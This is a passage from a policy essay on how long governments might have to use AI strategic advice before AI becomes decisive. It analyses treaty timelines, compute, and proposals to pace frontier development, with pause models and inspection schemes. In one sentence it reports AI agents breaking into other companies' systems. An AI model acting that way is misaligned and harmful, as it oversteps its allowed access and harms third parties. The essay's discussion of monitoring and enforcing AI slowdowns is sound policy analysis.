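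The test ban's eight years are misleading, though. For most of that time, the two sides disagreed about inspections for underground tests. The Soviet Union feared that inspectors would discover how much it had exaggerated its supply of deliverable weapons, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. In October 1962, the Cuban Missile Crisis brought both countries close to nuclear war. The following summer, negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty, which made the inspections unnecessary, and reached agreement in 12 days. The US Senate approved the treaty within two months.

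At that pace, a treaty would fit in the 12-month window with about three months to spare. A good AI advisor might have suggested the narrower ban years earlier, but the leaders might not have accepted it until they had come so close to war. The minister's treaty could be harder to narrow, because a secret training run produces no fallout for other countries to detect.

### More thinking in each month

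AI systems can do a lot of mental work even in a short window. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated that the total mental work done by AI was growing more than twentyfold a year, while human research effort was growing by less than 5 percent. If AI labour grows twentyfold over a 12-month window, AI systems do more work in that window than they would have done in six years at the starting rate.

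About 55 percent of the year's AI labour happens in the last three months and only 18 percent in the first six, while the ministry is still adopting its advisors. The minister has to start on her emergency order by the end of the tenth month, which leaves four months to use them. Those months contain about 40 percent of the year's AI labour, equivalent to two and a half years at the starting rate, which is plenty for analysing one order.

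Slow decisions gain much less. Suppose the window lasts 24 months, AI labour grows twentyfold each year, and a treaty takes 12 months to negotiate. The minister must choose what to negotiate by the end of the first year, when AI systems have done less than 5 percent of the work they will do over the two years. The remaining work can still help her during the talks, but by then it may be hard to change their subject.

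A long window is more useful than a short one, even though growth is slower. If the same twentyfold increase took two years instead of one, AI systems would do twice as much work along the way, and people would have twice as long to use it.

### What gets faster and what doesn't

AI labour can greatly speed up analysis, drafting and scenario work. A think tank studying Kenya's future might list social, economic and technological factors, break each into parts, and judge how likely and important each part is. Elicit's chief executive thought in 2025 that tools built on existing AI could already do this better than any human analysis, because people can look at so little of the evidence. An AI advisor could assess hundreds of possible responses to a treaty for the minister in the same way, and redraft the text for each one.

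But drafting is only part of the delay. Suppose AI had cut New START's negotiations from eleven and a half months to one. Ratification took another ten months, so the treaty would still have taken eleven. Adding six months for adoption brings the total to 17 months, five months past the end of a 12-month window.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this mismatch by imagining that all the scientific and technological developments from 1925 to 2025 had happened in ten years. People would have landed on the Moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. If political events had sped up as much, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that deciding within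 24 hours would have been much riskier.

Faster technological change is dangerous if people still think and learn at the usual pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. They think AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological development in less than a decade. A smaller acceleration would create the same problem to a lesser degree.

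Institutions have fixed schedules too. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest one reason may have been a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice. A government can change a rule like this quickly, but elections are harder to move. Political terms usually last years, so whoever is in office when a short window opens will probably still be there when it closes.

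Trust also takes time to build, though AI might help with some of the obstacles. AI delegates could exchange secrets while negotiating, report only the agreed deal and forget everything else. In principle, this could have helped with the Soviet fear of revealing that they had exaggerated their weapons claims. But each government would first have to trust that the delegates would forget, which could require a separate round of inspections.

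### How quickly people can reflect

Some decisions depend on people's values as well as facts. The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity would work out what is ultimately valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* uses a description from the Global Priorities Institute that allows the period to last tens of thousands of years. In 2018 MacAskill, a philosopher who helped popularise the idea, imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years.

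Such a long delay would be extremely hard to enforce. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* excerpts an article in which Hanson, an economist, argues that many small, connected choices add up to irreversible change within a few decades. Preventing this for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. A reflection of a few months would largely avoid this problem, and *For A Deep Reflection* argues that AI could make something like the long reflection fairly short by doing an enormous amount of the thinking.

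*How long is the long reflection?* (Torges 2026) agrees only in part. It distinguishes learning (forming more accurate beliefs) from becoming (changing what one values and how one decides). AI can speed up learning enormously. But if people are still making the decisions, they must either defer to the AI's conclusions or understand them. Deferring can be instant, but even with help, people understand at something closer to normal human speed.

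Torges expects deferring to AI systems to become common, because the systems will keep proving right and people who defer quickly will have an advantage over those who don't. A minister who deferred could make decisions in minutes. But if she approved everything her system recommended, she would have handed over her decisions, and the system would no longer be an advisor in the sense that matters for the window.

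Relying on AI may also make understanding harder. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI help, but those who lost it after about ten minutes then did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The effect may not carry over to a ministry using AI for several months, and an AI that coached officials might avoid it. But the trials are a reason to doubt that using AI every day will be enough for people to keep up with it.

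Becoming is harder to speed up. Suppose an AI simulated a wiser version of someone and reported that, after enough reflection, they would want to fill the universe with a particular crystal. Hearing this wouldn't make the person value the crystal. Other ways of simulating their reflection might give other answers, and Torges sees no neutral way to choose between them. Letting an AI decide would raise the same question about values, because the person would still have to choose which AI. In his view, people change their values through experience and practice, on the timescale of a human life. AI can help them as a teacher or friend would, but it can't change their values for them.

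People who think there are objective moral facts have more reason to hope for speed, because an AI might discover those facts. Torges replies that people would still have to care about them, and might find them alien or abhorrent at first.

His argument strongly challenges the idea that a month of AI labour could settle what humanity ultimately values. It matters less for the minister's treaty, which depends mostly on facts that can be learned, such as whether inspectors could catch cheating. During the window, governments mainly need to avoid deciding the deepest questions by accident.

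People could use a short window to make temporary decisions. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill imagines a convention where representatives of every country have one month to write a constitution for a world with advanced AI. If a month isn't enough, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate. He thinks the whole process might take months, or thousands of years if people want to do all the reflecting themselves. A month-long convention could fit into a short window even if the reflection couldn't.

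Temporary arrangements can also become permanent, by accident or design. Forethought describes leaders who secure power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use the twenty to secure forty. A provisional constitution would therefore need to prevent the people in charge from extending their own authority.

### Problems that can wait for better AI

The usable time also has to cover many decisions at once, so it would help to know which can wait. On the simplest view, almost all of them can, and people should work only on alignment for now. This view holds that a superintelligence that doesn't share human aims will take over, so the other problems won't matter, and that one that does share them can solve those problems.

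MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, searching for new drugs by hand today has limited value. But they argue that people should prepare early if a problem will arise before AI can manage it, or if the chance to solve it will disappear before then. They also favour early work that would bring good AI advice to decision-makers sooner or give more people access to it.

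A human power grab could happen before superintelligence exists, so we may not be able to rely on superintelligence to prevent one. Someone might use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country or an AI company. They would then control the better AI that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

Agreements to share power also have an early deadline, but for a different reason. While neither the United States nor China knows who will win the race to superintelligence, each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to make that deal. The minister's treaty has a similar deadline, because a country that is clearly ahead would gain much less from slowing down.

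Governments can sometimes postpone the problem. For example, they could agree that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems without wide approval, which would leave time to consult better AI about how to divide those systems. But they would have to agree early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last important one had stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years.

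The test is useful, but it depends on guessing the order in which AI abilities and dangers will arrive. Someone who expects a danger to arrive late may wait too long to deal with it. But people who settle things early have worse advice than they would have later. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreements that take effect only after a trigger, such as limits on claiming space resources that apply once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Governments can then finish the slow negotiations beforehand without applying the rules too soon.

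### Who gets the advice first

AI companies can use their best models before the public can, so the window may open earlier for them. It closes for everyone at the same time, because nobody else is safe once one actor can dominate. In the 12-month example, suppose the company starts using a good strategic advisor on the first day but releases it four months later. That leaves no time to spare for the minister's emergency order (12 − 4 − 6 − 2 = 0). The company's staff can consult the advisor throughout the year and need almost no time to adopt it.

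During a fast takeoff, four months could also make a large difference in quality. A company negotiating with a government over safety rules might have a much better advisor than the government does. Competition gives companies a reason to release models quickly, but a company using its best model to speed up its own research has a reason to wait.

Governments may fall behind even after a model's release. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the strongest models available to the public. Politicians may also distrust AI advice or follow only the parts they like. They could already get better advice from impartial experts, but they often choose advisors for loyalty, personal acquaintance or shared ideology. The six months in the example could therefore be too short for some governments, especially those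 that use AI to support what they already want to do.

Access might be even narrower, with superintelligent advice going only to company leaders or a small group in one country. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that such a group would be hard to hold accountable. They favour wide access to advice, with limits on dangerous knowledge such as how to design biological weapons. Otherwise, people trying to prevent a seizure of power could have very little time to use AI advice, even if those most able to seize power have a long time to use it.

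### Computing power for advice

Even a released model needs chips to answer questions, and its best answers can need a lot of them. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes how OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored higher on a hard mathematics test when it used more computing power on each problem. OpenAI plotted computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step multiplies it by the same amount. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* distinguishes the computing power used for training from the computing power used each time a model answers. A company pays for training once but for longer reasoning with every question.

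The benefit of longer reasoning may be growing. In November 2026, James Tillman wrote for Forethought that some models now keep improving with far more computing power per task than they ever used in training. If the same is true of strategic questions, a government that can pay for long reasoning will get better advice from the same model than one that can't.

A rough calculation suggests that ordinary advice for governments would take little compute. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier count of AI researchers: OpenAI can generate 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses 500,000 to do one person's daily work. If 200 governments each ran the equivalent of 1,000 full-time AI staff, they would use 100 billion tokens a day, or 1 percent of the total. Giving a billion people one such AI worker each would take 50 times as many tokens as OpenAI can generate.

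Deep strategic advice could take much more compute. If good answers needed a hundred times as many tokens, the 200 governments would use all of OpenAI's capacity. During a software-driven takeoff, the company could instead use those chips to run AI researchers, and each month of extra research might be worth more to it than the governments' fees. It would still need revenue and government goodwill, so it probably wouldn't stop selling advice, but it might raise prices or limit how long its models can think about a customer's question. There is little direct evidence yet of how companies would make this choice. A company could use the longest reasoning for its own few strategic decisions even if it couldn't spare enough chips to offer the same to 200 governments.

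## What would lengthen the window

The window gets longer if useful advice arrives sooner or decisive capability arrives later. A small team can make useful advice available sooner by building better advisory tools. Delaying decisive capability is harder, because rival companies or governments usually have to slow down together.

### Getting good advisors sooner

General progress in AI will probably produce better advisors eventually. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes four ways to get particular tools sooner.

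One way to lengthen the window is to supply data and tests that would make good judgment easier to train. For example, someone who wants AI to help ministers avoid blunders could collect records of past blunders. A good test also gives AI companies something to compete on. The benchmark of conditional forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute expects to report on in early 2027 could help in this way.

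Developers can also improve scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and ways to check its work. Scaffolding might split the minister's treaty question into hundreds of conditional forecasts and combine the results. The next model may make this work obsolete, but it's still worth doing if it improves advice during a few critical months.

Another method is to influence how computing power is shared out. Once AI does most research, whoever controls the chips largely decides which tools improve. Before then, people who want better advisors could persuade company leaders and governments to set aside some chips for developing them.

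Finally, many obstacles to adoption have little to do with the AI itself. Officials may need a simpler interface, a supplier they trust or a guarantee that secret documents will stay secret. Solving these problems early could shorten the six months the ministry needs to adopt an advisor, which would add usable time even if the window stays the same length.

Forethought estimates that such work might bring the most obviously profitable or fashionable tools forward by only a few weeks or months, because companies will build those anyway. Tools with weaker commercial incentives might arrive many months or even years sooner. These estimates are judgments and aren't based on data. Several companies now sell AI forecasts, so there is probably less to gain from work on forecasting than there was in 2025, while advice on treaties still has few customers.

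Developing useful AI advisors even a few months sooner can make them available before AI becomes decisive, rather than after. Suppose AI will become decisive in May 2028 and good at strategic advice in July 2028, so the window is minus two months. If a team brings the advice forward by four months, to March, a minister gets two months with a good advisor before AI becomes decisive.

The main objection is that better advisors may speed up decisive capability too. An AI that is good at predicting which policies will work may also be good at predicting which experiments will work, and poor judgment may be partly what holds back automated research. If a project brings good advice forward by four months and decisive capability forward by one month, the window grows by three months. If it instead brings decisive capability forward by five months, the window shrinks by one month.

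This is a serious objection to training models in general judgment. It has little force against simpler interfaces or faster security clearance, which don't make AI better at research. AI companies are already working hard on research judgment, so a small outside project probably adds little to that danger. Forethought separately warns that coordination tools could help a small group seize power or let people make more credible threats.

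### The 2026 proposals to slow down

A slowdown lengthens the window only if it delays decisive capability by more than it delays useful advice. If a rule holds back every new model by four months, and good strategic advice needs one of those models, useful advice and decisive capability could both arrive four months later, leaving the window the same length.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that they asked for preparation for a slowdown, not for a slowdown to start. The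 letter therefore does not directly lengthen the window, but it could save months later if governments would otherwise have to invent inspection methods in a hurry.

That same month, OpenAI paused its own training after its agents broke into other companies' systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the pace of AI might have to slow to give society time to "harden". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) points to the problem that each company may be willing to slow down only if the others do.

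In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, hoping to gain "even an extra year or two". His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier.

Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version on its own. But Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

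The waiting period would add much less than a year. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and top-expert-dominating AI by 3.5 to 5 months, assuming it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that it would delay superintelligence by about four months, and that Anthropic's 14-day version would delay it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates use AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

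Assuming top-expert-dominating AI would be decisive, the 60-to-90-day wait lengthens the window by 3.5 to 5 months if useful advice already exists, or by 1.5 to 3 months if good advice arrives only with the superhuman AI researcher, which the wait also delays. In the earlier example of a 12-month window, the minister could consult her advisor about an emergency order for 7.5 to 9 months instead of four, but her 12-month treaty would still come 1 to 2.5 months too late.

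The wait could also help the public catch up. It restricts only AI research done with a new model, so a company could release the model to ministries while its own researchers are still waiting. Usually the company's staff have the best advisor first.

Anthropic has also delayed a training run by six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, but the company's other research continued. Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect.

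The delay from OpenAI's proposal is harder to estimate in months. The Next Web reported on 30 November that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one, so the delay would last as long as the safeguards took.

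Companies would also need to agree on how to measure a model's ability. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. He also warned that a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which favours checkable tasks such as hacking and coding over advice on treaties.

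### A ten-year delay

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* goes much further. In this scenario, which the group recommends but doesn't predict, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises the terms of the deal. The two countries reach it in 2029, pause development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited facilities.

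If the window closes when superintelligence arrives, the plan adds about ten years to it. For at least the last five of those years, governments could consult AI as capable as the best human experts, so even the strategic window might be long enough for several treaties. But AI at that level might also give a decisive advantage to a country that secretly broke the deal, so those five years depend on the inspections.

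| Proposal | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| July employees' letter | None directly | None directly |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | About 4 months for 60 days |
| OpenAI's agreed limits | Depends on safeguards | Depends on safeguards |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Not comparable | About 10 years |

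One reader of the announcement objects that the plan assumes political leaders will accept the view of AI behind it by 2028. The same reader thinks the US government might take over the AI companies, and doubts that a deal with China is compatible with keeping them private. The ten years are therefore an estimate of what the plan would achieve if governments adopted it, which is far from certain.

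### A 12-month pause that adds five months

Chips can pile up during a pause just as they do during any long wait for better AI. In November 2026 the economist Li Gan worked out how much of a pause this could cancel. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period from an automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI, which takes 18 months at full speed. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over that period:

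dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

K is the company's total computing power, x is the share it spends on making AI more capable, and φ(F) is how productive AI of capability F is at research. Computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. After a 12-month pause, the company has four times as much computing power, so research at each level of capability goes twice as fast.

If the pause comes at the very start, the 18 months of development then take only 11.2 months. Takeoff ends 23.2 months after it began, so a 12-month pause has delayed it by 5.2 months. More generally, if a pause of p months begins in month s, takeoff ends in month T:

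2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(s/12) × (2^(p/12) − 1)

A later pause delays the end by more, because less of the work remains for the extra chips to speed up. The table applies Gan's equations to the window, assuming that AI becomes decisive at the end of takeoff. The last column assumes that AI becomes good at strategic advice halfway up the capability scale, which happens in month 15.1 at full speed. All figures are in months:

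| 12-month pause begins | Takeoff ends | Window if advice is useful from the start | Window if advice becomes useful halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 18.0 | 18.0 | 2.9 |
| Month 0 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 2.1 |
| Month 12 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 1.7 |
| Month 15.1, when strategic advice becomes useful | 28.6 | 28.6 | 13.5 |

A pause shortens the strategic window if it comes before AI can give good strategic advice, because AI passes through the important range faster afterwards. The same pause lengthens the window by more than ten months if it begins as soon as the minister has a good advisor.

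Waiting until month 15.1 to pause is risky because more dangerous AI would already be running during the pause. If safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the chance that people lose control of AI. If safety research works and companies move their spare chips to it, an extra month of delay still reduces the risk until month 16.7, according to a simpler calculation that leaves out chip growth. A pause in month 15.1 could therefore be worthwhile, but the margin is small.

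Governments can also preserve the whole delay by restricting research after the pause. If the company cuts the share of its computing power used for capability research from half to an eighth, the extra chips no longer speed up that research, and every milestone arrives exactly 12 months late. The company can use the remaining chips for safety research or to serve customers.

In the safest version that Gan considers, all the spare computing power goes to safety research and customers get none until takeoff ends in month 30, so the minister has no advisor until then. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 2 percent if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes. In a less restrictive version, customers go without for 7.5 months and then get 39 percent of the computing power, and the risk is 8 percent. Since ordinary advice for 200 governments might take only about 1 percent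 of OpenAI's capacity, a law could reserve that much for them even in the safest version.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent are AI Futures Project's judgments, and companies in the model always obey the rules. They also keep buying chips at the same rate, although investors might not pay for chips that nobody could use to build better AI. If chip growth stopped during and after the pause, the full 12-month delay would remain. If research speed instead rose in proportion to computing power, a pause at the start would delay the end of takeoff by only 2.8 months.

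### Rivals during a slowdown

If the leading country pauses alone, the pause can last only until a rival catches up, which could take about a year. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the rival starts six months behind but needs 12 months to overtake a leader that has stopped. The rival slows down because 81 percent of its progress at first comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

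If both countries pause, neither falls behind, but each may fear that the other will secretly restart. This fear becomes more reasonable over time because chip growth shortens the time a cheater needs to catch up. A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months, one that cheats after a year needs 8.6 months, and one that cheats after two years needs 5.7 months. Inspectors must therefore find violations faster the longer the pause lasts.

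Gan calculates how long both countries would find it worthwhile to pay for enough inspection. In the main example, this is 18.9 months, far short of the five-year pause in Plan A. Halving the cost of inspection extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement impossible from the start. With a verified promise to do equal safety research, the original 18.9 months becomes 25.5. Gan chose the countries' costs and benefits for illustration, so the exact durations are less useful than the general result that a long agreement needs inspections that get faster or cheaper, or slower growth in the number of chips.

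Competition between companies causes a similar problem. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that three racing companies get through takeoff in 18 months, while a common rule that best served all three would stretch it to 69 months, adding more than four years to the window. But at that pace a foreign rival would overtake them after about 14 months, so the rule would have to include that rival.

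One company's restraint achieves much less in this model, because its competitors slow down less than it does. Amodei replies that good practices spread without a law. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then become more interested in adopting the practices. This might work for a cheap safety test, but it's less likely to work for a delay that makes a company lose its lead.

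The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which five AI companies and the chipmaker Nvidia joined in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits. It doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, and in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

### Costs, enforcement and capture

Slower progress may do serious harm to people who are ill or poor. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Of Gan's two pauses, even the one with the smaller loss gives up 4 percent of the value of AI services over five years and about half of it over the first two. Amodei answers that progress will still seem fast. The public would also lose little from his waiting period, since people could use new models during it.

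Other critics think the proposals are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines that runaway self-improvement leads to extremely dangerous AI after only six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks at most. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international deal.

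A wait is also hard to enforce, because the use it forbids happens inside the company. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact model, and use that model only for safety testing during the next 10 days. The wait could later rise to 90 days. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, such as to stop a harmful model that is already loose.

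The hash would prove which model the company had declared, but not that its staff had left it unaltered. Evaluators inside the company could check some of this, but they would have trouble telling safety research from capability research, since the same experiment can serve both. AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power a company may use for AI research. An inspector would still have to check what the company was using its chips for.

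Some opponents think the leading companies want rules that keep competitors out. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". This is a reasonable worry about compulsory audits and risk assessments, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. It applies less to a wait that covers only models significantly more capable than earlier ones, because the wait would mainly hold back the leaders, including Anthropic. A badly drafted threshold could still delay a small company that was trying to catch up.

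### Advice to slow down, and slowing down to get advice

Governments may need good AI advice to decide whether and how to slow AI development, but they may need to slow it before good advice exists. If each required the other first, governments would be unable to do either.

People don't need excellent advice to decide that they want a slowdown. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and a driver can brake without knowing where the edge is. Before any AI had clearly become a good strategic advisor, more than 1,200 employees asked for the means to slow AI down.

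Developers don't have to wait for a slowdown to build advisory tools. Forethought points out that people can usually build helpful tools without anyone's agreement, while delaying a dangerous technology more often requires consensus. Better tools could then help governments reach that consensus. But the advisors would be hard to trust, because the companies that sell them have a stake in whether governments slow AI down.

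This circular problem is hardest to escape when governments have to choose when to pause. With Gan's equations, a 12-month pause can leave a strategic window of two months if it starts before strategic advice becomes good, or more than thirteen months if it starts afterwards. A government therefore has to recognise when the advice has become good, which is difficult while strategic judgment is so hard to test. If it acts too early, it could use up its pause before its advisors are good enough to help.

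A short slowdown is unlikely to give governments enough time to arrange a longer one. Amodei's wait adds at most about five months before top-expert-dominating AI, while New START, a fairly quick treaty, took 21 months. Governments would therefore have to develop inspections and negotiate most of the terms before they had good strategic advisors. In the example where advice becomes useful halfway through takeoff, they would then have less than three months to start the pause.
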